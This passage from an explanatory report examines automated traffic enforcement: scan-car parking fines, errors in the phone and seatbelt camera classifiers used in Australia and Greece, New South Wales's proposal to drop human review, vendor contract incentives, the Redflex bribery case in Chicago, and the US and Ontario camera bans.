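- In four of the nine municipalities, staff decided entirely from photographs in an office.
- Three sent a warden to the car if the office staff were unsure.
- Two always sent a warden.

The office staff have no official time limit, but the Amsterdam broadcaster AT5 reported that they judge tens of images a minute. At 20 a minute, they would spend three seconds on each image.

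About 10% of scan-car fines are cancelled on objection, five times the share for Dutch traffic fines. The regulator concludes that more than 10% are wrong. This is likely but not certain, because some municipalities' figures include fines cancelled for other reasons. In a survey by the broadcaster NOS, reported by the magazine LINDA., Utrecht and Rotterdam upheld 75% of objections, Amsterdam 66% and The Hague 37%. The municipality of Rotterdam says a person is always involved in assessing these fines, but this evidently does not prevent many mistakes.

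The regulator also warns municipalities against judging the process by the accuracy of the plate reader. In its worked example, scanning wrongly flags only 0.2% of cars, but across 370 million scans that leads to about 750,000 wrongful fines, or 15% of all fines. These figures are estimates that rest on the regulator's assumption that one wrongful fine per 1,000 scans goes uncontested. The study also states that scan cars have sharply increased the share of wrongful fines, but acknowledges elsewhere that its data are too incomplete to compare scan cars with wardens on foot.

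Most of the problems it describes have little to do with reading plates. A warden on foot can see that somebody is unloading a van or waiting for a passenger, but a few photographs from a passing car may not show this. Disabled drivers have a particular difficulty because their permit is a paper card that belongs to a person rather than a vehicle, so the register may not include it and office staff may not spot it behind the windscreen.

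One mistake can also lead to several fines when the car returns before the first letter arrives. One resident received nine wrongful fines and a wheel clamp after reporting a new plate that the municipality failed to store properly. In January 2025, seven of the nine municipalities required people to pay while their objection was pending, though some have since changed this.

Municipalities use scan cars because a higher chance of being caught persuades more people to pay, and paid parking keeps some traffic out of town centres. In *beantwoording Kamervragen van het lid Schilder*, interior minister Heerma (2026) told parliament that reducing errors was primarily up to the municipalities, and acknowledged that human checks do not guarantee a correct result.

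### Scan cars in France

French municipalities have set their own charges for unpaid parking since 2018. ANTAI sent 16.3 million parking notices in 2024, but this total includes cases found by wardens on foot as well as by scan cars. The French data protection authority, CNIL, has accepted scan cars as a first check, but an officer must then establish that the driver did not pay. Drivers first object to the municipality or its contractor, so cancellation figures are spread across hundreds of places.

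Scan cars also raise a privacy problem that speed cameras largely avoid. VTC (2023), a Flemish data protection regulator, pointed out that scan cars collect location data on everyone who parks, including the majority who follow the rules.

### Cloned plates, old records and foreign cars

When a plate is cloned, the camera reads it correctly and the register lists its rightful keeper, but the plate is on someone else's car. BNMA (2026) reprinted the case of a driver who faced £8,500 in ULEZ penalties but had never driven the car in London. A serious accident had kept the driver from appealing in time, and bailiffs were about to visit. TfL cancelled the penalties once it had evidence. The British vehicle licensing agency reported that cloning had risen 9% in the previous year.

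TfL says that 94% of outstanding ULEZ penalty debt on British vehicles comes from "persistent evaders", whom it defines as having at least four unpaid penalties. Many of them are probably refusing to pay, but someone whose number plate has been cloned and who misses the penalty letters looks the same in the data.

Old or incorrect records cause a steadier flow of mistakes. London's tribunal allowed 1,330 appeals in 2025-26 because the recipient was not the registered keeper at the time, and 400 because the charge had already been paid. In the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Transport for London (25 016 428)* (2026), a man complained that TfL had sent him several penalties although his car met the standards. TfL offered him a payment.

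Foreign vehicles are harder still, because finding the keeper requires another country's register. TfL has used a collection agency for this. The Guardian reported in January 2024 that the agency had sent EU drivers more than 320,000 penalties since 2021, and that authorities in five countries accused TfL of obtaining keepers' details unlawfully. Some of the penalised cars met the emissions standards, but their owners had not registered them with TfL. The Hague also struggles to collect parking fines from foreign drivers, and in a government answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the minister saw similar problems in Dutch zero-emission zones.

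### New York's bus-mounted cameras

New York's MTA also puts cameras on buses to catch vehicles that block bus lanes and stops or double-park. The City of New York's *MTA bus camera violations* lists fines from $50 for a first offence to $250 for a fifth within a year. Cameras generated 93% of the city's bus-lane and bus-stop tickets in December 2024, according to Streetsblog NYC (2025).

In 2024 New York City's bus cameras wrongly ticketed about 3,800 vehicles on two routes. Jalopnik's *New York City's $83 Million AI Bus Cameras* explained that nearly 900 of them were legally parked, and the others should have received only a warning because the routes were still in their introductory period. NBC New York reported that the parking errors happened because nobody had programmed the cameras to recognise the legal parking zones that interrupt the bus lane on 79th Street.

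George Han, who parked in one of these zones, told OPB (*Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers*, 2025) that he had received more than ten tickets, including three in one day. According to Motor1, a person reviews every citation, but the photographs showed a car beside the kerb on a bus route, and a reviewer using the same incorrect map would have had no reason to reject them. The MTA refunded people who had paid.

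The MTA credits the cameras with a 5% increase in bus speeds and a 20% drop in crashes involving buses. It is hard to say how much of this the cameras caused without a comparison with similar routes that had none.

### Which checks catch which errors

| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | Blurred or dirty plates | Confident misreads, wrong records |
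| Second read | Chance misreads | Damaged plates that look wrong every time |
| Comparison with make and colour | Most misreads | Clones on similar cars |
| Warden at the car | Loading, disabled permits, legal parking zones | Payments for a mistyped plate |
| Linked permit register | Disabled permits | Loading, permits nobody has linked |
| Second database search at night | Payments missed during an outage | Permanently wrong records |

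With a confidence threshold, staff check only the reads the software is least sure of, which takes little work. In the invented example, suppose the least certain 2% of reads contained 80% of the misreads. If staff corrected all of those misreads, the number of wrongful fines would fall from 1,960 to 392 a day. The threshold would make little difference to Dutch parking enforcement, where the plate readers are already accurate.

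Sending a warden helps much more there, and the cost may be manageable. At the Dutch rate, a scan car that makes 1,200 scans an hour produces about 16 fines, so a warden would have at least 16 parked cars an hour to visit. The regulator's study does not compare error rates between municipalities that always send a warden and those that never do. That comparison would show how much the visits reduce errors.

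Linking permits to plates is cheaper per case but shifts some work to the permit holder. Since 2024, disabled drivers in the Netherlands have been able to link their card to up to three plates in an app. They need a digital government login to do this, and someone who travels in many different cars may still have to rely on the paper card.

Capping the number of fines per vehicle can limit the damage from mistakes that get past all these checks. Five of the nine Dutch municipalities had a cap or an automatic alert. One stopped after three fines in two weeks and investigated, while another allowed up to five a day.

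## Detecting phone use and missing seatbelts with computer vision

Enforcing phone and seatbelt laws by camera requires interpreting images of what people in a moving car are doing, whereas speed cameras measure speed and parking cameras look up a plate in a database. New South Wales has used cameras to enforce the law against phone use since December 2019 and against missing or badly worn seatbelts since July 2024. Other Australian states, Greece and the Netherlands now use such cameras, and an English region has tested them.

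### From photograph to fine

A camera beside or above the road photographs every passing vehicle through the windscreen, usually with an infrared flash. A classifier, a program trained on labelled pictures, scores how closely each picture resembles an offence. Pictures that score above a set threshold go to staff. The system deletes the rest, usually within an hour in New South Wales. A lower threshold catches more offenders but gives staff more false alarms to sort through.

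Victoria reviews pictures in several stages, according to *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026), a report by the state's auditor-general (VAGO). An employee of the contractor, Jenoptik, discards pictures that are obvious mistakes. A team leader checks the camera session, for example whether the trailer stood in the right place. Two more employees then judge each picture independently, and if they disagree, the team leader decides. The police receive the remaining pictures, including those that the contractor's staff are unsure about, and decide whether to issue a fine.

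The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a shorter process in Queensland. The contractor's staff see a cropped picture that hides irrelevant details. If they suspect an offence, two people at the Queensland Revenue Office, the state's fines agency, make the decision.

### Why a gesture is harder to judge than a speed

Software that detects phone use can only be checked against the opinion of people looking at the same picture, because there is no reference instrument like the ones laboratories use to test radars. Queensland's transport department therefore audits its classifier every week by comparing its results with human assessments. This audit finds cases where the software and the staff disagree, but it misses errors that both make.

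A photograph may show only a dark rectangle in a driver's hand, which could be something other than a phone. *AI road cameras rake in $100m as drivers fight fines* (Collis, 2026) quotes Avinash Singh, a defence lawyer whose firm has had clients fined over wallets, glasses cases and battery packs. Singh has a commercial interest in such disputes, but Jenoptik itself gave the Victorian auditors a picture of a wallet as an example of an object staff could mistake for a phone.

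In 2024-25, 88% of seatbelt fines from New South Wales cameras were for wearing the belt incorrectly, according to figures from the motoring organisation NRMA reported in Xinhua's *Seatbelt fines issued in Australian state surge by over 2,000 pct* (2026). The sash must cross the chest and the middle of the shoulder and never go under the arm, according to the NSW Government's *Buckle up*. It may slip for a few seconds when a passenger leans forward to pick something up, and a photograph does not show how long it was out of place. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, mentions an Indian priest who was ticketed because a long beard hid the belt.

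A police officer who stops a car can look again and ask questions. In Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing* (2025), the committee's chair, James Lister, recalled constituents who had a medical reason for not wearing a seatbelt. Police had accepted the doctor's letters they carried for years, but after the cameras arrived, they received fines and learned they needed a new form.

### How many flagged pictures show an offence

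Most people wear a seatbelt and leave their phone alone, so the base rate is low. In Victoria, 0.47% of road users broke these laws in the third quarter of 2025, according to a government website that VAGO cites. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of offences and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. (These two rates are invented.) Its precision is

b × s ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

where *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of offences it catches and *f* the share of other road users it flags. Among 100,000 road users there are 470 offenders, of whom it flags about 447. It also flags 995 people who did nothing wrong. Precision is 31%, so more than two in three flagged people are innocent.

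The classifiers in Victoria and Queensland have much lower precision than this:

| | Victoria, July 2023 to September 2025 | Queensland, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Software examines | 31.4 million vehicles | 208.4 million assessments |
| Contractor's staff check | About 4.6 million | 2.7 million |
| Police or fines agency check | About 220,000 | 137,000 |
| Fines | 188,493 | 114,000 |
| Fines as a share of flagged cases | 4% | 4% |
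| Share rejected at the last stage | 8% to 20% | 17% |

The Victorian figures for the two checking stages come from VAGO's rounded rates. For every 1,000 vehicles, the software flagged 147, the contractor passed on 7 and the police fined 6. The software therefore flagged about 14% of the vehicles in which nobody was fined, compared with 1% in the invented example.

Staff rejected 96% of the flagged pictures, so those pictures did not lead to fines. A low threshold is a reasonable choice as long as people check the results, because staff can discard a false alarm in seconds, but nobody will see an offence that the software has deleted. The extra work is fairly modest. Victoria's contractor had to look at about 5,600 flagged pictures a day, which would take one person less than eight hours at five seconds each, though the later checks take longer.

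VAGO concluded that this process works as intended and reduces the risk of incorrect fines. It did not re-examine a random sample of the fines, so its report gives no error rate for them.

### Offences that the software misses

None of these counts includes offenders whom the software failed to flag, so the true base rate must be somewhat higher than 0.47%. An agency can estimate how many offenders the software misses by checking a sample of rejected pictures, as New York's comptroller did for speed cameras, but the sample has to be large. If the Victorian software caught 95% of offences, 10,000 rejected pictures would contain only about four missed offences.

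Victoria fined someone in one of every 167 vehicles, and Queensland in one of every 1,800 assessments. Queensland can count the same vehicle twice, once for phones and once for seatbelts, but this explains only a small part of the gap. Queensland's drivers may comply more because its fines are about three times as high. Queensland's software may also miss more offences. In February 2025 Michael Berkman, a member of parliament, asked for the false positive and false negative rates from the system's accuracy tests. The transport minister gave no figures in reply and referred him to the treasurer (Queensland Parliament, *Question on Notice No. 81*, 2025).

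Privacy rules limit how long an agency can keep pictures for such tests. Victoria requires pictures that the software rejects to be deleted within 24 hours, or within six months if the department needs them for monitoring. VAGO found that the department had kept some test pictures for longer, and that pictures had remained in Jenoptik's backups for seven years. Six months should be enough to check a sample, so the state can probably measure accuracy without weakening the rule.

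The Victorian department approved a new software version in March 2024 but had no records of what happened after a trial on two cameras. Until December 2025, it could not be certain which version the cameras were running, so it could not reliably link a change in accuracy to a change in the software.

### Two different counts in New South Wales

The best-known rejection rate comes from New South Wales. Collis reported that in the first year of seatbelt enforcement, the software flagged 85,328 potential offences, which led to 72,104 fines after human review. This implies that reviewers rejected 15.5% of the flagged cases. However, the NRMA counted 126,728 seatbelt camera fines in that same year, 2024-25, which is impossible if the software flagged only 85,328 cases.

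The larger figure is probably complete, since Collis also cites the state revenue agency's figure of more than 126,000 fines. The smaller pair comes from unspecified "parliamentary data", so its dates and definitions are unknown, and it may cover only about half the year. NRMA's *most common offences caught on camera nsw* gives almost 70,000 seatbelt fines for January to July 2025, or roughly 60,000 for January to June. Subtracting these from the year's 132,755 seatbelt fines, which include about 6,000 from police officers, leaves about 70,000 camera fines for July to December 2024, which is close to 72,104.

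WhichCar reported a similar number of fines, about 75,000, and said 140 million vehicles had been scanned since enforcement began. That scan count seems to cover more than half a year of traffic.

The word "flagged" is probably misleading as well. The 15.5% rejection rate in New South Wales probably measures how often the final reviewers disagree with earlier human reviewers. It is close to the rate at the last stage of review in Victoria and Queensland, after the contractor's staff have removed most of the mistakes. If the 85,328 cases had come straight from the classifier, its precision would be 85%, about 20 times that of the systems in those two states. The software's actual precision is likely to be far lower.

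### Mistakes that reviewing the picture does not prevent

Queensland doubles the demerit points for a second phone or seatbelt offence within a year. Between November 2021 and August 2023, its system wrongly gave double points to 1,842 drivers after cameras detected passengers without seatbelts. Information Age reported that 121 drivers had their licences suspended and another 632 went on good-behaviour bonds. The transport minister at the time, Mark Bailey, said the offences and fines were correct and only the double points were wrong. An official checking the photograph would have seen a real offence and approved it, so catching the mistake required checking the penalty against the driver's record.

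The 2025 audit also found that the department had not carried out the full ethical risk assessment that state policy has required since September 2024, so the department did not know whether it had identified every risk. Smy's *Privacy concerns raised over ‘unfair’ AI-assisted mobile phone and seatbelt camera fines* reported this as a warning that the state might have broken privacy law and fined people unfairly. The auditors listed unfairness and loss of privacy as risks, but did not report finding either.

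Western Australia has more direct evidence of questionable fines. It issued more than 53,000 seatbelt fines between 8 October 2025, when it began fining drivers, and 17 April 2026. According to 4X4 Australia, 3,381 people asked for a review and the transport department withdrew 2,043 fines. That is a 60% success rate, almost twice the Dutch rate for traffic fines.

Just under 4% of the fines were withdrawn. As with other fines, this is not an error rate, especially since only about 6% of recipients asked for a review. Drivers also complained of getting several fines in quick succession, before they could correct what they were doing.

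Cedar News' *AI traffic cameras fine 300,000 WA drivers in first year* (2026) gives a much higher total for the first twelve months, but the cameras also catch speeding. In 6PR's *‘Robodebt on wheels’* (2026), Ross Taylor of the Seatbelt Advocacy Group put the number of fines at roughly 85,000 by the end of November, apparently for seatbelts alone. If that is right, daily seatbelt fines have roughly halved since April. Drivers may have adapted, or the state may have become more cautious after its Road Safety Commission began a formal review of the cameras. Four fixed cameras were due to start issuing fines on 1 December 2026.

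### The leaked figures from Athens

A pilot with eight cameras in Athens generated about 13,000 cases in April and May 2026, according to figures that Greek media obtained and Carscoops summarised in *AI Cameras Fined Empty Seats For Not Wearing Seatbelts*. Police officers had time to review 5,500 cases and approved 400. Carscoops called this a 3% approval rate, but that counts the 7,500 unreviewed cases as rejected.

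The officers rejected 3,800 of the reviewed cases because the evidence relied on average-speed measurements, for which Greece had no legal framework. These rejections don't show how well the software recognises phones or seatbelts. Officers approved 400 (about 24%) of the remaining 1,700 or so cases, which were mostly for phones, seatbelts and similar offences. They found that the software had mistaken vapes and other dark objects for phones, missed seatbelts worn over dark shirts and reported unbelted passengers in empty seats.

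The Greek classifier's precision of 24% is about six times that of the Victorian software, which VAGO's auditors considered good enough. The leaked Greek numbers are unofficial and the definitions may differ, but the numbers do not show that the classifier was unusually bad. The pilot's more obvious weakness was a shortage of reviewers, who checked only 42% of the cases.

The Greek transport ministry published more favourable figures. It had confirmed 2,453 fines between late March and late May, received 420 objections and accepted 52 of them, mostly because of medical emergencies. The ministry's count starts slightly earlier and may include other offences, but these differences seem too small to explain why it has six times as many confirmed fines as the leak suggests. The low number of successful objections is also weak evidence of the software's accuracy, because police removed its mistakes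 before anyone received a fine.

### Dutch and British deployments

The Netherlands uses new "focus cameras" to catch drivers holding phones. They accounted for 59% of the phone offences recorded in the first four months of 2026 (79,014 of 134,752), according to justice ministry figures in Security Management, a Dutch trade publication. By then 40 cameras were working, and the ministry planned to have 50 by the end of the year. Police officers who stopped drivers recorded 11,594 seatbelt offences over the same four months. The ministry's figures do not show how many of the cameras' pictures reviewers rejected.

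In England, the West Midlands Combined Authority tested two cameras on trailers in Birmingham and Wolverhampton from 19 to 31 March 2026. *Two weeks, 19,000 road offences* (Musa, 2026) reported that they detected 17,225 potential seatbelt offences and 1,920 potential phone offences in those 13 days. Authorities in the region normally fine about 2,000 drivers a year for using a phone.

These cases are only suspected offences. People checked a sample of 8,024 images to confirm the system's accuracy, but Musa does not report the result. Fewer than 800 of the cases would be real offences if the counts came straight from the software and its precision was as low as in Australia, but most could be real if staff had already filtered them. West Midlands Combined Authority's *"Belt up and switch off" Mayor issues urgent warning* nevertheless presents the total as "nearly 19,000 driving violations".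 The authority took no action against the drivers, and the police are considering whether to use the technology for enforcement.

### Whether the cameras prevent crashes

The Victorian Auditor-General's Office found that Victoria does not know whether its cameras reduce crashes, injuries or deaths. Before the programme began, the department collected no data on crashes linked to phone use or missing seatbelts, and existing records do not reliably identify them. Annual road deaths rose from 266 in 2022–23 to 295 in 2024–25, but many factors other than the cameras could explain the rise.

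The evidence on behaviour is mixed. The share of road users breaking these laws fell from 0.69% to 0.47% in two years. In its business case, the state had expected the share to halve every year, to about 0.17%. In surveys, the share of people who admitted using a phone while driving stayed at 51% or 52% from 2022 to 2024, and improper seatbelt use rose slightly. The drop in offences may have occurred because people learned where the cameras are, or because the police moved the trailers to places with fewer offenders. An independent evaluation found that a camera fine changes an offender's behaviour less than a fine from a police officer or an appearance in court. Its second part, due in May 2027, is supposed to address crashes.

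Supporters can reasonably argue that fewer offences should mean fewer deaths, because using a phone while driving is dangerous and seatbelts save lives. But this does not show how large the benefit is, and a driver who wears the shoulder strap under one arm does not run the same risk as one without a belt.

### The proposal to remove the human check

In July 2026, WhichCar reported that the New South Wales transport agency had proposed ending human review of phone and seatbelt fines. At present, trained staff check every picture that might show an offence. Under the proposal, every step from the photograph to the penalty notice would be automatic. The proposal is part of the state's 2026 Road Safety Action Plan, which also includes trials of automated enforcement technology. The agency had not yet put the proposal to the government.

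The best argument for cutting human review is that it takes time and labour. VAGO noted that better software would reduce the need for it. Fines could also arrive sooner, which would help drivers who might otherwise repeat a mistake for weeks. Human reviewers are also fallible and may approve cases after barely looking at them, as in New Orleans.

But the savings would probably be small. Cameras in New South Wales produced about 257,000 phone and seatbelt fines in 2024-25. If the final reviewers reject 15.5% of cases, they see about 304,000 a year. Two people spending 30 seconds each on every case would need about 5,100 hours, the work of three or four full-time employees. The first screening could require about six more employees if the software's precision is 4% and each picture takes five seconds. Even if the reviews require several times as many employees, their wages would be small compared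 with the fines, which bring in more than A$100 million a year.

At a 15.5% rejection rate, removing only the final check would have added about 23,000 seatbelt fines in 2024-25, worth nearly A$10 million at the current A$423 each. Some of those drivers may have been guilty but photographed too unclearly to prove it. At 4% precision, removing every check without raising the threshold would produce 24 wrongful fines for each correct one.

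The agency would therefore have to make the software much more selective. For example, it might accept one wrong fine in 100 and want to catch 80% of offenders. With 0.47% of road users offending, the software could then wrongly flag only about one in 26,000 of the rest, whereas in Victoria it flags about one in seven.

Critics compare the plan with Robodebt, a federal scheme that automatically calculated welfare debts and that a court later found unlawful. The comparison is partly fair, because both leave recipients to find any mistakes, and Western Australia's experience suggests that few people try. But Robodebt relied on a flawed method of estimating income, whereas a camera fine comes with a photograph that the driver can examine. The state may need new legislation, because under the reasoning in *Pintarich* a notice that no official has considered might not count as a decision.

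A more cautious version would issue fines automatically only for the highest-scoring pictures and leave the rest to staff. New South Wales could test this without fining anyone automatically. Staff would still judge every case without seeing the score, and the agency would count how often they rejected pictures the software would have approved alone. If they rejected none of 3,000 such pictures, the true rejection rate would be below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. The agency would need separate results for phones, belts worn incorrectly and belts not worn at all, since a missing belt is probably much easier to recognise than a misplaced one. As of February 2026, Collis noted, the state had not published even a basic rejection rate for its phone cameras or the number of camera fines it later withdrew.

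## Contracts, corruption and public resistance to cameras

How an agency pays the private company that runs its cameras can affect where the cameras go, how strictly the company's staff judge doubtful cases, and how much the public trusts the fines.

### What each kind of contract rewards

An agency can pay a vendor for each ticket, give it a share of the fines or pay a flat fee. *Caution*, a 2011 report by the US consumer group PIRG, also describes "cost-neutral" contracts, in which the city owes a flat monthly fee but can postpone any part that the fines do not cover.

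Suppose a red-light camera issues 300 tickets a month at $100 each, and drivers pay 80% of them. The vendor receives $20 per ticket, 35% of the money collected or $4,000 a month. The second row uses the 36% drop in violations that Retting and colleagues found after Philadelphia lengthened its yellow lights. (The other figures are invented.)

| Situation | Tickets | Vendor, per ticket | Vendor, 35% share | Vendor, flat fee | Vendor, cost-neutral | City's surplus under flat fee |
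|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera as installed | 300 | $6,000 | $8,400 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $20,000 |
| City lengthens the yellow | 192 | $3,840 | $5,376 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $11,360 |
| Staff let 60 doubtful tickets through | 360 | $7,200 | $10,080 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $24,800 |
| Camera moves to a junction with few violations but bad crashes | 40 | $800 | $1,120 | $4,000 | $3,200 | −$800 |

A vendor paid per ticket loses more than a third of its income when the city corrects the timing of a yellow light, and earns a fifth more by approving doubtful cases. A vendor paid a share of revenue has the same incentives, and also gains from higher fines and tougher collection. With a flat fee, the vendor earns the same in each of these cases, but the city still gains from extra tickets. The vendor also has reason to sell more cameras and to spend as little as possible on running each one.

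A cost-neutral contract works like a flat fee unless the camera issues too few tickets to pay for itself. This exception mattered in Roseville, California, where a 2008 contract let Redflex veto camera sites. According to PIRG, the company found that a camera would not pay for itself at any junction on the city's list unless the city also fined drivers for rolling through right turns on red. The city refused, and the contract ended before anyone installed a camera. Tallahassee's original contract limited cameras to sites with an agreed number of violations per day, unless both sides decided otherwise.

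Washington, D.C., switched to paying its camera vendor a flat fee in 2002 after critics complained about the profit motive. In 2005 it added a bonus of roughly $20,000 for every 2,500 tickets above 53,750 a month. The Washington Times (2005) reported that officials expected as many as 130,750 tickets a month, at which the vendor would earn $1.3 million, including about $600,000 from the bonus.

Some places now prohibit such terms. Bothell, Washington, allows payment only for the value of equipment and services (City of Bothell, 2021). Monthly fees have become more common than payment per citation, according to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's *Seven Red Flags in ATE [automated traffic enforcement] Contracts* (2024). But revenue sharing continues in Georgia, where The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that the vendor RedSpeed installs school-zone cameras at no cost to the cities of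 Gwinnett County and keeps 35% of the fines.

New York City's five-year contract with Verra Mobility, which took effect in January 2026, is worth $998 million, according to MarketBeat. Verra Mobility told investors in its annual report that the contract includes performance standards and financial penalties for missing them. Such penalties can make up for the main weakness of a flat fee if they cover the accuracy of reviews as well as camera upkeep.

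### The Redflex bribes in Chicago

Chicago's red-light programme grew to 384 cameras, the most in the country, while its vendor, Redflex, was bribing John Bills, the official who managed it. In 2003 Bills, an assistant transportation commissioner, sat on the committee that recommended Redflex for the first contract. Until about 2011 he used his position to win the company more work, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former City of Chicago Transportation Official Sentenced to Ten Years for Corruption*. In return Redflex gave him cash, meals, golf outings, flights and hotel rooms.

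Most of the cash went through Martin O'Malley, a friend of Bills. Redflex hired O'Malley as a contractor and paid him bonuses as the city added cameras. O'Malley testified that he often handed Bills envelopes of money over restaurant meals. He also used Redflex money to buy a condominium in Arizona that Bills treated as his own.

Chicago paid Redflex about $25 million between 2004 and 2008. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, O'Malley's commissions rose after Karen Finley became the company's chief executive in 2007, and the city awarded Redflex another $33 million without competition, then $66 million for nearly 250 more cameras. The city rescinded a no-bid contract after a rival complained, and Bills then helped bias the next tender in Redflex's favour. The usual total of $124 million adds all three amounts, so it may include the cancelled contract.

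Prison Legal News' *Red-Light Camera Company to Pay $20 Million Settlement to City of Chicago* put the bribe at $2,000 per camera. At that rate, 384 cameras would come to $768,000, somewhat more than the roughly $680,000 that prosecutors cited, according to Route Fifty's *Red-Light Camera Company Finalizes Legal Settlement With Chicago* (2017). Either way, Bills had a personal interest in the number of cameras, regardless of the junctions' crash records.

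The Chicago Tribune exposed the scheme in 2012, nine years after it began. Federal investigators interviewed many of Bills's colleagues and arrested O'Malley in 2014. O'Malley then explained how the payments worked, according to an FBI account reprinted by American Security Today.

In January 2016 a jury convicted Bills on all 20 counts, including bribery, fraud, extortion and filing false tax returns. The judge sentenced him to ten years in prison and ordered him to repay about $2 million. Finley and O'Malley pleaded guilty to conspiracy. Finley received 30 months and O'Malley received six. Finley also received a concurrent 14-month sentence for a bribery scheme in Ohio, according to Prison Legal News' *Red Light Traffic Camera CEO Sentenced for Corruption in Ohio and Illinois*.

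Redflex itself avoided prosecution by agreeing to cooperate, according to KJZZ's *Red-light Camera Company Redflex Reaches Settlement With DOJ* (2016). In February 2017 the company agreed to pay Chicago $20 million. By then the cameras had brought in more than $600 million in fines and fees.

In January 2020 Martin Sandoval, a former chair of the Illinois senate's transportation committee, pleaded guilty to taking bribes. They included more than $70,000 linked to SafeSpeed, another red-light camera company. He took that money in return for protecting the industry in the senate. SafeSpeed denied knowing about the payments.

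Bribery means that nobody can assume Chicago needed as many cameras as it installed or put them in the right places, though it doesn't make a photograph of a car running a red light any less accurate. Replacing the vendor, Redflex, didn't solve every problem, because the city then began ticketing drivers after yellow lights of less than three seconds.

### Whether cameras exist to raise money

In June 2025 the Dutch justice minister conceded much of what critics of traffic fines allege, telling parliament that governments had repeatedly raised the fines to avoid painful cuts to the justice budget and that the fines had become disproportionately high. The public prosecution service recommended reversing those increases, which would have cut the fines by 30%. The minister refused, mainly because this would cost up to €300 million a year, but also because a sudden cut might encourage bad driving.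 Skipping just one year's inflation adjustment would cost about €20 million annually.

The Dutch case is strong evidence that revenue affects the level of fines, but weaker evidence that it affects the use of cameras. Under Dutch budget rules, the justice ministry has to cover the loss if it lowers fines, while the general budget covers the loss if drivers commit fewer offences. The ministry therefore has a financial reason to keep fines high but little reason to want more speeding. It also considered buying extra cameras to pay for lower fines, but the minister shelved the idea after the prosecution service objected that it would overload the criminal justice system. A government that cared only about revenue would probably have bought the cameras.

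When a city reserves camera fines for road safety programs, those programs still depend on people continuing to speed. Toronto used camera fines to pay for school crossing guards (C$31.2 million) and 18 traffic police officers (C$3.9 million), according to the City of Toronto's *Supplemental Report on the Safety Impacts of the Cancellation of the Automated* (2026). When Ontario banned the cameras, the city asked the province to take over these costs.

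Georgia law presumes that a police force uses speed detectors for something other than safety if speeding fines reach 35% of its budget. The text of the Georgia General Assembly's *HB 225*, an unsuccessful repeal bill, shows that this presumption long excluded penalties from school-zone cameras. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that a new bill would count these penalties towards the state's cap on fine revenue.

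A camera that raises a lot of money may be on a dangerous road, or on a wide, safe one where few drivers find the speed limit reasonable. The Government of Ontario's *Replacing speed cameras with traffic-calming measures* cites 30,000 tickets issued in three weeks in Vaughan and a Toronto camera that brought in C$7 million. These totals show that many people were speeding, but not why the cities chose those sites.

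To test whether a city placed its cameras for safety or revenue, a researcher could take every location the city considered, including the ones it rejected, and check whether past injuries or expected tickets better predicted where the cameras went. Cities rarely publish the rejected sites. In Toronto, more than 90% of the first 50 camera sites were next to schools, which suggests a safety purpose but doesn't explain why the city chose those schools. The clauses in Tallahassee and Roseville suggest that money sometimes decided where cameras went.

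The evidence that a need for revenue affects ticketing is better for police officers than for cameras. Garrett and Wagner found in 2009 that counties in North Carolina issued more traffic tickets in the year after their revenue fell. A city short of money can install more cameras or lower the speed at which they trigger, though it cannot order extra tickets from them directly.

### US referendums and state laws

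Opponents in the United States have mostly relied on ballot measures and legislation. Houston's voters rejected red-light cameras in 2010 by about 53% to 47%, and voters in several other cities also rejected them. Some cities have voted to keep their cameras, including East Cleveland, Ohio, in 2011. Texas banned red-light cameras in 2019 but let cities with existing contracts finish them. Verra Mobility warns investors about ballot initiatives and bans, and notes that attorneys general in Arizona, Tennessee and Virginia have issued opinions that restricted cameras or changed how programmes operate.

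Vendors also have political influence. Fortune (2025) reported that RedSpeed and a competitor, Blue Line Solutions, had contributed about $500,000 to Georgia campaigns in recent years. School-zone cameras had raised more than $112 million for 54 of the state's cities and counties since 2019.

The Georgia General Assembly did not pass the repeal bill in 2025. In 2026 it passed *HB 651*, which requires local referendums. Rough Draft Atlanta's *Speed camera installed near school zone intersection in Norcross, Georgia, residential neighborhood* (2026) lists the other terms: a fixed $75 penalty, clearer signs, accuracy tests, operation only during school hours and no fines for drivers up to 10 mph over the limit. Cities must spend their share of the fines on public safety.

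Voters must approve any programme that continues after June 2027, according to WSB-TV. RedSpeed argues that its cameras change behaviour, since 93% of drivers caught in spring 2026 did not receive a second citation. This is weak evidence, because a driver caught in May had only a few weeks to be caught again.

### Ontario after its ban

Ontario went further than Georgia and banned speed cameras. Premier Doug Ford's government announced the ban in September 2025, when more than 700 cameras were operating in over 40 municipalities. Ford called the cameras a "cash grab". More than 20 mayors asked for changes to the programme instead of a ban, according to CHCH's *Ontario tables bill to ban speed cameras; premier calls them cash grabs*. CP24 (2025) reported that the government limited debate and consultation, and that the bill passed by 69 votes to 41. The cameras stopped issuing fines on 14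 November.

The government argued that a fine that arrives weeks later does not stop a driver from speeding at the time. It offered municipalities C$210 million for speed bumps, roundabouts, signs and police enforcement. The camera ban applied to every municipality at once, regardless of its record, so it is an unusually good test of the cameras' effects.

Toronto compared speeds at 104 former camera sites:

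| Speed limit | 11 km/h or more over, with cameras | After removal | 16 km/h or more over, with cameras | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.8% | 19.3% | 1.4% | 7.2% |
| 40 km/h | 1.5% | 5.5% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| 50 km/h and above | 1.6% | 7.8% | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| All sites | 2.0% | 8.1% | 0.6% | 2.9% |

The speed that 85% of drivers stay at or below rose by an average of 4.8 km/h. City staff found that their two ways of measuring speed differed by less than 1 km/h, so the change of method cannot explain the increase. Staff did not compare these sites with streets that never had a camera.

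Carscoops' *Toronto Pulled Its Cameras And Speeding Jumped 480%. The Math Says Relax* (2026) played down the most dramatic figure, a 480% rise in the share of drivers going at least 16 km/h over the limit on roads with limits of 50 km/h and above. That share rose from only 0.5% to 2.9%, but the change is not trivial, because it means one driver in 35 now goes that fast, up from one in 200.

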